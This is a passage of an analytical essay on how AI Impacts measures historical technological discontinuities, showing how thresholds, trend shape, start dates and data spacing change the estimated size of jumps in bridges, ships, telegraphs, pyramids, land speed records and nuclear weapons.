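| Doubling every two years | 32 times | about 10¹⁵ times |

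A technology that improves 1% a year improves by a factor of about 2.7 in 100 years (1.01^100). One that doubles every two years doubles 50 times in a century, improving by a factor of about a million billion. The third row uses the average rate that Singh and colleagues estimated across modern technologies, and even at that rate, a large discontinuity would require a 36-million-fold improvement. The lower threshold is more realistic, but the improvement it requires still ranges from about 10% to 32-fold.

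Nuclear weapons had about 2,400 times the relative effectiveness of the best earlier explosive. If the relative effectiveness of explosives had been doubling every two years instead of every 605, nuclear weapons would have been just under 20 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the discontinuity would have been moderate.

The catalogue contains real examples too. In 1957 an experiment shot small pellets into space, and a day later they were 864,000 kilometres away. The previous altitude record was about 1,340 kilometres, so this was an improvement of roughly 645 times. Altitude records had been doubling about every 3.7 years, however, and the pellets come out only 35 years ahead. (Measuring them after one day was a somewhat arbitrary choice, as Grace acknowledges, since they kept going.)

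Physicists who slow down light produced an even larger multiple. Their metric is the group index, the factor by which a material slows a pulse of light compared with its speed in empty space. A 1999 experiment raised the record from 3,000 to 17.6 million, a nearly 5,900-fold increase that counts as 37 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Washington Monument counts as 106 years, although it improved on its predecessor by only 6%.

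So the objection is correct about the arithmetic, but whether this is a fault depends on what the number is for. Calendar years are the right unit for measuring how much preparation time people lost to a jump, because a technology that arrives 35 years early removes 35 years of warning in any field. A fixed number of years is a bad test of how unusual a jump was for its field, because slow fields reach it more easily.

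The dates in the catalogue fit the objection but don't prove it. Grace reports that most of the discontinuities came after 1800, which may be because the records are better. She also reports that they haven't obviously become more frequent since. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced a robust discontinuity, seven happened by 1960. Faster progress in recent decades would make the thresholds harder to reach and could produce this pattern. But nine events are very few, and AI Impacts didn't choose its trends to represent each period fairly.

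### A clock that runs on technology

The reader who made this objection also proposed replacing calendar years with some measure of general technological progress. The reader suspected that many more discontinuities would then appear, possibly including AlexNet.

On such a graph, each century of ancient history would take up less of the bottom axis than the twentieth century. If one calendar year today contained as much general progress as ten years in an earlier reference period, a threshold of 100 reference years would be ten calendar years away. A technology that doubles every two years would then have to improve 32-fold to reach it, instead of 10¹⁵-fold.

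Giving early years less weight would also change ancient trends. The Eiffel Tower's jump of 9,449 years comes from a rate averaged over nearly 12,000 years, almost all of them before modern industry. If each year before 1800 counted as a tenth of a later year, that period would shrink to 1,264 weighted years, the earlier rate would rise to 13 centimetres per weighted year, and the jump would be about 1,000 weighted years. If each early year counted as a hundredth, the jump would be about 156 weighted years.

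As those two results show, the main difficulty is deciding how much progress each year contained, which changes the size of the tower's jump by a factor of more than six. No agreed index of technology reaches back to the pyramids, and the patents that Singh and colleagues used cover only modern times. Building an index also means deciding how much weight to give to ships, books or explosives. If the index includes the technology under study, a jump in that technology raises the measured rate of progress, which makes the jump look smaller.

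The remedy also adjusts only for the period, but technologies in the same period improve at very different rates. In any given year the clock runs at the same speed for bridges and computer chips, so a fast field still needs a much bigger improvement than a slow one to get 100 units ahead. Correcting for that requires a measure from the field itself, such as its doubling time, or the length or scatter of its earlier trend.

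AI Impacts' researchers answered some of the readers' other questions, such as how they found their cases and why so few date from before 1700. They don't seem to have published a reply to the objections about thresholds.

The robust judgement is only a partial answer. Researchers consider the shape of each trend, so they can exclude records from slow fields, such as Beauvais. But they judge only records that have already passed the ten-year line, so they can't add records from fast fields that fall short of it. In computer chess, Grace found the trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it was "eye-catching", but the catalogue leaves that point out.

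## How the shape of the trend changes the result

To extend a trend, a researcher has to choose a type of curve, and the records often fit more than one. The imaginary technology that rose from 400 to 600 units in a century and then reached 800 was 95 years ahead of a straight line but 66 years ahead of an exponential curve. If its progress had been slowing towards a ceiling of 700 units, the old trend would never have reached 800, so the jump would represent infinitely many years of progress.

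AI Impacts uses a few rules to limit the choice of trend shape. Its researchers expect a line or an exponential curve, and they lean towards the exponential when a case is ambiguous. They usually treat a trend that doesn't bend upward as linear. They don't generally search for other curves that might fit better.

Treating a trend that doesn't bend upward as a straight line keeps the results finite, because a rising line eventually reaches any value, while a curve that levels off may not. If progress has been slowing, a line through the first and last records before the jump is steeper than the recent trend, so the jump equals fewer years of progress than it would at the recent rate.

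There is a good case for the rule against searching for better fits. Someone who can choose any curve after seeing the jump can usually find one that makes it disappear. Allowing only two shapes makes this harder, but some jumps may then appear only because the real trend had a third shape.

### The first transatlantic telegraph

The choice between the two permitted shapes can change a result tenfold. Until 1858, ships were the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the average speed, in knots, of the fastest system that could carry a 140-character message. The length matters because the first cable was so slow that operators needed more than 16 hours to transmit a message from Queen Victoria. Grace estimates that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. For 140 characters, though, the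 cable averaged about 455 knots.

Ships had gone from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 3.17 knots in 15 years, or about 0.211 knots a year. The cable, which began working two years later, was 440.6 knots faster than the best ship. At 0.211 knots a year, that is 2,085 years of progress. Subtracting the two years that had passed leaves 2,083. (AI Impacts publishes the figure as 2,085, apparently without the subtraction.)

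On an exponential trend, speed in the same ship records grew about 1.7% a year, doubling every 41 years. The cable was 32 times as fast as the best ship, which is five doublings, or 205 years of progress. Subtracting the same two years leaves 203.

The straight line reaches the cable's speed in about the year 3942, and the exponential curve reaches it in about 2062, some 1,880 years earlier. Yet the two curves are never more than about 0.1 knots apart between 1841 and 1856. The researcher who judged the steamship *Oregon* thought that even its lead of 1.4 knots might be noise, so the ship records of those 15 years could hardly show which curve was right.

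AI Impacts used a linear trend. The later history of ocean liners supports that choice because, as Korzekwa points out, it shows that steamship progress was linear overall, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

### Ten events on two curves

The next table gives both readings for each of the ten events that produced a large robust discontinuity. These are new calculations from AI Impacts' dates and values, using its usual method. The last column shows the one reading AI Impacts reports for each event.

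| Event | New record ÷ last record | Years ahead of a line | Years ahead of an exponential | AI Impacts' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.8 | 35,775 | 8,510 | Exponential |
| *Great Eastern*, by tonnage | 6.0 | 1,787 | 416 | Exponential |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 32 | 2,083 | 203 | Line |
| Second working telegraph | 78 | 1,329 | 12 | Line |
| Paris Gun | 2.5 | 227 | 61 | Line |
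| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 4.1 | 351 | 101 | Line |
| George Washington Bridge | 1.9 | 132 | 54 | Line |
| First nuclear weapons | 2,432 | 3.8 million | 6,802 | Exponential |
| First intercontinental missile | 35 | 524 | 28 | Line |
| Yttrium-based superconductor | 2.7 | 140 | 33 | Line |

A few figures differ slightly from the published ones. For example, AI Impacts gives 1,335 years for the second telegraph, and its *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives 352 years for the flight.

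All ten events are more than 100 years ahead of a linear trend, but only five are more than 100 years ahead of an exponential one: the pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph, nuclear weapons and, only just, the transatlantic flight. All ten are at least ten years ahead of either trend, so they all count as jumps, but whether the other five count as large depends on which trend is used.

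Seven of the ten published figures are based on a linear trend, which is surprising for a group that favors exponential trends in doubtful cases. Two of those seven events, the first telegraph and the flight, represent more than 100 years of progress under either a linear or an exponential trend. The other five count as large only if the trend is linear.

For the bridge, the Paris Gun and the superconductor, the linear and exponential figures differ by a factor of between two and a little over four. That is less than for most of the others, but their linear figures aren't far above 100 years to begin with. The superconductor raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin. The earlier trend had gained 0.41 kelvin a year, so the extra 58 kelvin equalled 141 years of progress. Measured as a percentage, the earlier trend had gained about 2.8% a year, which makes the same step worth about 34 years.

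The second telegraph has a more serious problem, because its prior trend runs from the ships of 1841 to the cable of 1858 and so includes the first cable's jump. On an exponential curve, speed seems to have doubled every 3.2 years over that period. The second cable was 78 times as fast as the first, which is 6.3 doublings, or 20 years of progress. Subtracting the eight years that had passed leaves a jump of only 12 years. But ships had been doubling their speed every 41 years, so nearly all the apparent growth came from the first cable. It would be strange to call a further 78-fold improvement almost normal because a 32-fold one had just happened. The linear figure of 1,329 years isn't much more reliable, since its rate of 26 knots a year comes from the same jump.

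The missile's prior trend covers only eight years, from 1937 to 1945, during which the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic rose from 138 to 288 knots. The researcher admitted that the trend wasn't clear but accepted the missile's jump as robust because it was so big compared with any plausible trend. An exponential curve through those eight years seems plausible enough, and it puts the missile 28 years ahead, which is still a clear departure but far less than five centuries.

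Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Relative effectiveness rose by 1.35 between 800 and 1942, or about 0.0012 a year. At that rate, the gain of roughly 4,498 in 1945 represents 3.8 million years of progress. AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000 years is therefore the more cautious estimate, and the jump is one of the two largest on the list whichever curve is used.

Trends whose shape is unclear may be more likely to contain jumps. Grace found ten trends that looked linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had at least one discontinuity. The 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. Irregular technologies may jump more often, but the pattern may also be partly a product of the method. A jump can change the apparent shape of a trend, and a researcher who picks the wrong shape will find departures from it.

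### Averaging the two readings

A researcher unsure whether a trend is linear or exponential could average the sizes calculated under each assumption, and AI Impacts' spreadsheet does this in two ways. For each discontinuity, it gives the exponential assumption a weight between 0 and 1 and the linear assumption the remainder. The weights appear to be judgements of how exponential each trend looked. The published size is the one calculated under the assumption with more than half the weight, and the spreadsheet lists the averages beside it.

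If E is the exponential reading, L the linear one and w the weight on the exponential, the two averages are:

arithmetic average = w × E + (1 − w) × L

geometric average = E^w × L^(1 − w)

The geometric average is the weighted average of the logarithms, converted back into years. For the first telegraph, the exponential gives 203 years and has a weight of 0.35. The arithmetic average is 0.35 × 203 plus 0.65 × 2,083, or about 1,425 years, and the geometric average is 923 years.

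The pyramid and the *Great Eastern* have a weight of 1, so averaging doesn't change their exponential figures. The spreadsheet's values for the other eight events are:

| Event | Weight on the exponential | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | 0.35 | 1,425 | 923 |
| Second working telegraph | 0.35 | 868 | 254 |
| Paris Gun | 0.48 | 147 | 120 |
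| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 0.35 | 264 | 227 |
| George Washington Bridge | 0.40 | 101 | 92 |
| First nuclear weapons | 0.60 | 1,526,121 | 85,456 |
| First intercontinental missile | 0.20 | 425 | 292 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor | 0.35 | 103 | 85 |

All ten events stay above 100 years on the arithmetic average. On the geometric average, the bridge and the superconductor fall below 100 years, leaving eight events.

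A small change in judgement would have taken the Paris Gun off the list of large discontinuities. Its published size is the linear figure of 227 years, because the exponential had a weight of 0.48. A weight of 0.51 would have made it 61 years. This looks like the kind of ambiguous case in which AI Impacts leans towards the exponential, although the researcher described the altitude trend as "pretty straight". A small change in the weight would move both averages only slightly.

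The two averages are close for the flight but differ by a factor of about 18 for nuclear weapons. The arithmetic average adds years, so a very large reading dominates it even with less than half the weight. For nuclear weapons, 40 per cent of 3.8 million years is about 1.5 million years, to which 60 per cent of 6,802 years adds only about 4,100.

The geometric average uses the ratio between the two figures instead of their difference. For nuclear weapons, the exponential trend gives 6,802 years and the linear trend gives about 559 times as many. Giving the linear trend 40% of the weight multiplies the exponential figure by 559^0.4, or about 12.6, which gives roughly 85,500 years.

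In 1999, physicists slowed down light to a record that was 37 years ahead of an exponential trend and about 196,000 years ahead of a linear one. The researcher was almost certain that the trend was exponential and gave it a weight of 0.99. The weighted arithmetic average is still 1,995 years, because 1% of 196,000 years is nearly 2,000 years. The weighted geometric average is 40 years.

If the weights are probabilities, the arithmetic average is the expected size of the jump. But a 1% doubt about the curve shouldn't turn a 37-year jump into a 2,000-year one, especially when nobody would extend the alternative, a straight line, for 196,000 years. The geometric average is less sensitive to such extremes, but it doesn't work if one reading is negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. For example, if the imaginary technology had taken 80 years to go from 600 to 800 units, it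 would have been 20 years early on the line but nine years late on the exponential, which is a reading of minus nine.

Neither average describes a trend that anyone proposes. For example, no curve AI Impacts considered puts nuclear weapons 85,456 years ahead. Giving the two estimates separately is more informative, because readers can see whether they are 54 and 132 years or seven thousand and several million years.

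### The *Great Eastern* and a third curve

Some trends grow faster than exponentially. The best example in the catalogue is ship size, with the Royal Navy's largest ships again used as a proxy for ships in general.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* measures naval ships mainly by an old estimate of cargo capacity based on length and width. On this scale, the largest naval ship was 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 22,990 tons. At the navy's exponential rate, size doubled every 163 years, so this roughly sixfold increase would have taken 419 years. Subtracting the three years that had passed since 1855 leaves a jump of 416 years. The same calculation with the ship's weight gives 407 years.

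The navy's record tonnage grew unevenly, however. It took 167 years, from 1637 to 1804, to grow by two thirds, and then only 51 years to grow by another half. Using its usual method, AI Impacts therefore treats tonnage as linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards, and finds eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in naval tonnage alone. The largest is the iron-hulled *Warrior*, at 77 years.

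A single hyperbolic curve removes all eleven. In a hyperbolic trend, progress speeds up so fast that the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. The version that AI Impacts tried is:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the curve to the data. The formula implies that 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls by the same amount every year. Tonnage therefore rises faster and faster, and becomes infinite when 1 ÷ tonnage³ reaches zero.

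Between 1637 and 1855, about 94% of the starting amount was used up. At the same rate, the remainder would have lasted a little over 14 years, until 1869. The *Great Eastern* was big enough to use up nearly all of it at once, so the ship represents about 14 years of progress, or 11 after subtracting the three years since the last record. AI Impacts reports 11 years for tonnage, and Grace gives 13 for weight.

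We can use AI Impacts' three records to compare four possible curves, each passing exactly through the naval records of 1637 and 1855. The middle column of the table below shows each curve's value for 1804, when the actual record was 2,530 tons.

| Curve | Tonnage for 1804 | *Great Eastern*'s lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3,308 | 1,787 |
| Exponential | 3,100 | 416 |
| Hyperbola in which 1 ÷ tonnage falls steadily | 2,837 | 115 |
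| Hyperbola in which 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls steadily | 2,323 | 11 |

The more sharply the trend curves upward, the fewer years of progress the jump equals. For the same ship and the same two earlier records, the straight line gives about 160 times as many years as the steepest hyperbola.

### Whether a curve heading for infinity is a fair baseline

The hyperbola is a serious candidate because it fits the data. The steepest of the four curves comes closest to the actual record of 1804, and it describes two centuries of naval growth without changing shape halfway through. AI Impacts therefore thinks it plausible that the underlying process was closer to a hyperbola, and that the eleven naval jumps appeared only because an exponential was the wrong curve.

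A curve like this limits the size of any jump, though. The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than about 11 years early. A ship twice as big as the last naval record would have been 9.5 years ahead in 1858. The *Great Eastern*, at six times the last record, was 11.25 years ahead. An infinitely large ship would have been less than a month further ahead, so this close to the curve's date of infinity, a big ship and an impossibly big one get almost the same result.

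That date also keeps moving. The same formula, fitted to the first record and the latest one, gives these dates for infinitely large ships:

| Records available up to | Ships become infinitely large in about |
|---|---|
| 1701 | 1773 |
| 1762 | 1836 |
| 1804 | 1850 |
| 1855 | 1869 |

Someone who trusted the curve in 1701 would have expected infinitely large ships before the American Revolution. The predicted date mostly moved later as the navy built bigger ships, but faster growth could also move it earlier, as it did from about 1864 after the 1786 record to about 1850 after the 1804 record. So although the curve fits the whole series well in hindsight, it was a poor guide to when the trend would end.

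A curve heading for infinity must fail at some point, because ships can't be infinitely large, but the formula doesn't show when. An exponential curve eventually reaches absurd sizes too, but much later, which leaves more room to measure a jump first. The cube in the formula is another weakness, because it was chosen to suit these data. Replacing 1 ÷ tonnage³ with 1 ÷ tonnage moves the date of infinity from 1869 to 1997 and makes the jump ten times larger. AI Impacts has no explanation for why ship size in particular should follow a hyperbola.

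Neither the exponential nor the steep hyperbola fits what happened after the *Great Eastern*. Builders took a little over 40 years to surpass it, exceeding its length in 1899 and its gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, in 1901. The hyperbola implied a wait of about 11 years for a ship as big, and the exponential implied more than 400.

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the same ship and takes this wait, about 40 years, as the size of the jump. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the trend, because both dates are on record. But the result depends on what people wanted after 1858 as well as on what they could build. The *Great Eastern* lost money and never filled its cargo holds, so rival companies had little reason to match it quickly. The method also can't measure a recent jump until the rest of the field catches up.

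Somebody built this extravagant ship within a decade or two of the date when the trend would have reached infinity, and Grace is unsure what to make of the coincidence. Perhaps the forces behind the earlier growth kept every shipbuilder on the curve until they hit some limit. If so, the hyperbola described something real about shipbuilding before 1858, even though it could not continue.

So a hyperbola can describe past growth reasonably well and still be a poor way to measure a jump near its end. Researchers who use one should give the maximum possible result alongside the actual one. "Eleven years" alone suggests a minor advance, but "eleven years out of a possible 11.3" shows that the ship was about as far ahead as the curve allows.

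### Travel around the world

Researchers can also adopt a hyperbola without noticing, by fitting a straight line to the time a task takes. If the time for a journey falls by the same number of hours each year, the speed follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite when the time reaches zero.

Sempere's study of the fastest journeys around the world shows the effect in historical data. Sempere measured four jumps, first using the journey time and then its logarithm.

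| Year | Change | Years ahead, using time | Years ahead, using the logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | First explorers to later ones | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Long expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Ships and trains to aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

In every case, the jump is worth more years on a logarithmic trend than on a linear one, as expected for a metric that falls. In 1870, the record travel time dropped by 525 days, after falling by 0.69 days a year. On the linear trend, that is a jump of 740 years once Sempere subtracts the progress already due. On the logarithmic trend, the time had been halving about once every 700 years and then halved nearly three times at once, a jump of roughly 2,000 years.

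Gagarin's flight around the Earth took 108 minutes, about an eighteenth of the previous record. On a linear trend in journey time, it was only a year early, because aircraft had been cutting 6.1 hours a year from the record and few hours were left to cut. Even an instantaneous journey would have added less than four months to that result. The logarithmic trend has no such limit, because a journey time can keep halving without reaching zero. On that trend, the flight was 27.5 years early.

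Sempere points out that a straight line would soon have reached negative journey times, and thinks a hyperbolic or roughly exponential curve fits more naturally. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic figure for 1961. The choice matters less for 1586 and 1870, where both figures exceed 200 years, though Sempere's data are best from 1870 to 1961 and the earlier estimates are rough. Sempere is most confident about the 1931 jump, which is a moderate discontinuity whether it is measured as 11 or 40.5 years.

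The study also suggests why the right curve can depend on how broadly a researcher defines the metric. Ships became faster during the nineteenth century, then aircraft overtook them and improved in turn, and then a rocket overtook the aircraft. Sempere attributes the exponential shape of the overall record to this repeated overtaking, which nobody could have predicted from the progress of ships alone. Steamships crossing the Atlantic, by contrast, improved linearly. A linear baseline may therefore suit one kind of machine better, while an exponential may suit a task that successive machines perform. The transatlantic records fall between these cases, because the metric admits any means of crossing but almost all the data before the first cable and the first flight come from ships.

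## How the start date changes the result

Researchers who agree that a trend is a straight line can still disagree about where the line should begin. An early start date can include centuries of slow progress, which lowers the average annual gain. The calculation divides the jump by that gain, so a lower gain makes the jump look bigger.

### The same jump from different dates

The George Washington Bridge raised the record span from 1,850 feet in 1929 to 3,501 feet in 1931, a gain of 1,651 feet. AI Impacts equates this gain to 132 years of progress at the earlier rate, using a trend that starts in 1826, when the record was 577 feet.

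The calculation could equally start with the Niagara Clifton Bridge of 1869, at 1,260 feet. The record span then grew by 590 feet in 60 years, or 9.83 feet a year. At that rate, the George Washington Bridge's gain equals 168 years of progress, or 166 after subtracting the two years since the previous record. The table repeats the calculation for other starting records in AI Impacts' data. All the results except the one for 1826 are new calculations.

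| Start date | Record then | Growth per year up to 1929 | George Washington Bridge's lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 BC | 105 ft | 0.9 ft | 1,849 |
| 1377 | 236 ft | 2.9 ft | 563 |
| 1826 | 577 ft | 12.4 ft | 132 |
| 1834 | 889 ft | 10.1 ft | 161 |
| 1849 | 1,010 ft | 10.5 ft | 155 |
| 1866 | 1,056 ft | 12.6 ft | 129 |
| 1869 | 1,260 ft | 9.8 ft | 166 |

The start dates from 1826 onwards all give between 129 and 166 years. Among these dates, a later start can give a larger jump. Moving the start from 1866 to 1869 adds 37 years, because the trend then leaves out the 204 feet that the Niagara Clifton Bridge added to the record.

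Starting in 27 BC gives a jump of about 1,850 years, but that date is hard to defend because it averages the nineteenth century with 1,800 years in which spans grew by about a quarter of a foot a year. Nobody looking at the records in 1929 would have expected spans to go back to growing by less than a foot a year.

The Empire State Building is much more sensitive. In 1931 it raised the record for the tallest structure from the Chrysler Building's 318.9 metres to 381. AI Impacts starts the trend in 1884 with the Washington Monument and gets 19 years. These are the results for four start dates, again newly calculated except for AI Impacts' own choice:

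| Start date | Record then | Growth per year up to 1930 | Empire State Building's lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 5 m | 2.6 cm | 2,360 |
| 1311, Lincoln Cathedral | 160 m | 26 cm | 241 |
| 1884, Washington Monument | 169.3 m | 3.2 m | 19 |
| 1889, Eiffel Tower | 300 m | 46 cm | 135 |

In the first row, the record rises by 313.9 metres in about 11,930 years. At that rate, the building's extra 62.1 metres would have taken about 2,360 years. Subtracting the roughly seven months that AI Impacts counts between the two skyscrapers hardly changes the result.

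The last two rows are more troubling because their start dates are only five years apart. Between 1884 and 1930 the record rose by about 150 metres, and the Eiffel Tower contributed 131 of them. The Empire State Building looks only slightly early if the trend starts in 1884 and includes the tower's gain, but more than a century early if the trend starts in 1889 and leaves that gain out. Neither trend is well established, since the first rests on three records and the second on two.

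### When a jump becomes a new trend

After a jump, a researcher has to decide whether to expect more progress at the old rate or at a faster one. AI Impacts generally keeps the old trend after one jump, but after two in a row it measures the next record against a new, faster trend. The Empire State Building's trend starts in 1884 with the Washington Monument because that and the Eiffel Tower were both jumps. The next record, the Chrysler Building, was the third point of the new trend.

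Waiting to start a new trend after a jump makes sense because some jumps are isolated. Anyone who took the *Great Eastern* as the start of a new pace in shipbuilding would have been wrong for about 40 years. But when two jumps come in succession, waiting means that the second is still measured against the old trend, which may make it look far bigger than it would have seemed to people who had just seen the first.

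For example, the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, and the Meidum Pyramid reached 91.65 metres about 40 years later. AI Impacts uses an exponential trend from 10,000 BC to Djoser, over which heights grew by an average of 0.034% a year. At that rate, the 47% increase from Djoser to Meidum would have taken 1,114 years. Subtracting the 40 years it took leaves a jump of 1,074 years.

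Even with the old start date, Djoser's jump more than doubled the average rate, because the average runs up to the last record and so includes that jump. At the rate before Djoser, Meidum would have been over 2,300 years ahead. Moving the start to the previous record holder, the Anu Ziggurat of about 4000 BC, would instead reduce the lead to 289 years.

The next record was the Bent Pyramid, about 13 metres taller than Meidum. Two jumps had now happened in a row, so a new trend could start at Djoser. On a straight line from Djoser to Meidum, heights rose by 73 centimetres a year, and a new calculation puts the Bent Pyramid about 13 years early. AI Impacts gives 12 years but disregards that figure because the pyramid's date is too uncertain. One source dates it to 2605 BC and another to about 2600 BC, and using the later date would reduce the result by five years. If the old exponential trend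 were still used, the Bent Pyramid would be about 330 years early.

The new trend held for a few decades. Grace notes that five record-breaking pyramids took the height to 146.5 metres within about a century. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. If heights had kept rising by 73 centimetres a year, the record would have been almost three kilometres by 1311, when Lincoln Cathedral reached 160 metres. AI Impacts returns to a start date of 10,000 BC to measure the Washington Monument, so a start date can move back as well as forward. Its method allows this because a few slow years can make an apparently new pace look like noise in an older, slower trend.

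In practice, AI Impacts doesn't restart the trend after every pair of jumps. The superconductor temperature record had a 26-year jump in 1986 and a 140-year jump in 1987. The next record, 12 kelvin higher, counts as a ten-year jump because the trend still starts with the first superconductor. If the trend restarted in 1986, the earlier rate would be 58 kelvin a year, and the 12-kelvin increase would equal less than three months of progress.

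In the bridge series, the Wheeling Suspension Bridge of 1849 came after jumps in 1826 and 1834. AI Impacts puts it 70 years ahead of the previous trend, which matches a trend starting in 1377. A trend restarted in 1826 would rise by 39 feet a year, and the bridge would be 12 years behind that trend. The group admits that choosing the previous trend is hard for bridges, and Wheeling is not among the five bridges that still showed jumps when the group used other linear trends.

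### The land speed record

The land speed record has jumps of more than ten years only if its history is split into several lines. With that split, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The first jet-powered record holder, Craig Breedlove's *Spirit of America*, caused no jump. In 1963 it beat a 16-year-old record by only 13 miles per hour. In October 1964, three jet cars broke the record five times in less than four weeks. The table below includes three of these records and the two that *ThrustSSC*, a British jet car, set in 1997. The one-line results and the third figure in the last column are new calculations.

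| Car and date | Gain in mph | Years ahead of one line from 1898 | Years ahead with separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Monster*, 5 October 1964 | 21 | 3.7 | 12 |
| *Spirit of America*, 13 October 1964 | 35 | 5.8 | 13 |
| *Spirit of America*, 15 October 1964 | 58 | 8.8 | less than 0.1 |
| *ThrustSSC*, 25 September 1997 | 80 | −2.5 | 25 |
| *ThrustSSC*, 15 October 1997 | 48 | 6.9 | 13 |

The land speed record of 15 October 1964 was the biggest gain of that month. It would have been about 14 years ahead of a trend line starting in 1939, but it was less than two weeks ahead of the restarted trend. It was the third fast record in a row, and the new trend was already rising by several miles per hour a day.

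Changing the start date of the trend line moves *ThrustSSC*'s first record from late to early. Nobody had broken the land speed record for 14 years, and the car was late by one line starting in 1898 because it raised the record by less than 14 years of progress at that line's rate. A line starting in 1965, after the burst of jet records, rises by only about two miles per hour a year, which makes the car 25 years early.

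The argument for using one line is that the record had always moved in bursts. In 1927, for example, it rose by 29 miles per hour in under two months. A long average includes both the bursts and the lulls, and it doesn't require deciding where one period ends and the next begins.

The argument for separate lines is that they better match what people could have expected at the time. By October 1964 the record had been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year since 1939. The line from 1898 rises by 5.7 miles per hour a year, more than three times as fast, mainly because of progress that ended before the Second World War. Grace thinks it arguably makes sense to expect short-term trends to continue when they are as well defined as these.

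The separate lines seem better for judging how surprising the jet cars were, but their exact results depend on where they start. *Green Monster* was 12 years ahead of a line from 1939. The same calculation puts it 19 years ahead of a line from 1947 and only four years ahead of one from 1963. The pace changes whichever start date is used, and Grace considers that change more basic than the jumps under either reading.

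### How a faster pace can look like a jump

If a technology starts improving k times as fast, each year brings k years of progress at the old rate. After n years at the new pace:

lead over the old trend = k × n − n = (k − 1) × n

When the jet cars arrived, the annual gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, so k is about 91. The fast period ran from 2 October 1964 to 15 November 1965, so n is about 1.12 years. The lead, (k − 1) × n, is therefore 90 × 1.12, or roughly 100 years. If only the first and last records of that period had survived, the method would show a single jump of about a century.

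Drivers set seven more records in that period after the first. At a fixed old rate, the seven jumps would add up to the same 100 years, because each would be measured from the record before it. AI Impacts also updates the rate after each record and eventually restarts the trend, which shrinks the later jumps further. As a result, a change equal to a century of progress at the old rate can appear in the catalogue as two moderate discontinuities.

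The spacing of the data therefore affects how many jumps a researcher finds. If progress becomes k times as fast and records come every d years, each record is (k − 1) × d years ahead of the old rate. A record looks like a jump of at least ten years only if the gap before it is at least 10 ÷ (k − 1) years. When progress becomes ten times as fast, a gap of just over 13 months is enough. When it merely doubles in speed, records ten years apart look like moderate discontinuities, and records a century apart look like large ones.

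The data points for book production are a century apart. AI Impacts reports that the doubling time for output fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, which means the growth rate rose by a factor of about 2.4. A century of growth at the new rate equals about 240 years at the old one, so it would put production about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures the entry for 1500 as 180 years ahead, so most of that jump could come from faster growth during the century between data points.

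Records can also be missing because a technology improves for years before it qualifies for the metric. Grace suggests this happened with aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The record therefore shows sixteen years of rapid progress as a single jump, equal to 351 years at the earlier rate.

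This also affects how to interpret a pattern Grace found across the catalogue. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that a jump may be a warning of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the pattern may come from how discontinuities are calculated, since a sharp acceleration with gaps in the data will count as a discontinuity even if the technology never jumped. A discontinuity could still be a useful warning in that case, because progress would really have sped up.

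More records from the period around the apparent jump are the best way to distinguish a single jump from faster progress. Without them, researchers can look at what happened next. If progress returned to its old rate, a single jump is more plausible, although a short burst of faster progress would be followed by the same return.

### Guarding against a convenient start date

A researcher who knows which technology is supposed to have jumped could choose a start date that makes the jump look bigger, perhaps without realising it. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a set of University of Pennsylvania course slides, lists two remedies for this kind of freedom: committing to a method before doing the analysis (preregistration), and running every reasonable version of the analysis and reporting them all.

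Preregistering the start date would mean fixing a rule for choosing it before looking at the new record. The rule might be to use all the data, to use only the last 50 years, or to always restart the trend after two successive jumps. This works best for records that nobody has set yet, because whoever writes the rule already knows the famous historical jumps.

Even a strict rule can give a result that depends on trivial details. If the Washington Monument had been a metre and a half shorter, it would not have been a discontinuity. The Eiffel Tower would then have been the first jump and the Chrysler Building the second, so the new trend would have started in 1889. As a result, the Empire State Building's lead would have been 135 years instead of 19.

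The second remedy, specification curve analysis, deals with this better. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced it in *Specification Curve* (2015) because many results depend on choices that are defensible but arbitrary. Researchers first list every version of an analysis that is justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant. They then plot the results together to show which choices matter, and test all the versions jointly. The version published in 2020, *Specification curve analysis*, applies the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other on hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

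The first two steps are easy to apply to jumps in technology. The joint test is harder to adapt, because there may be only a few start dates, and they all reuse the same few records. But the range of results across start dates is still informative. The George Washington Bridge's jump is between 129 and 166 years for the start dates since 1826 in the table above, so it is large for all of them. For the Empire State Building, even the two latest start dates give 19 and 135 years.

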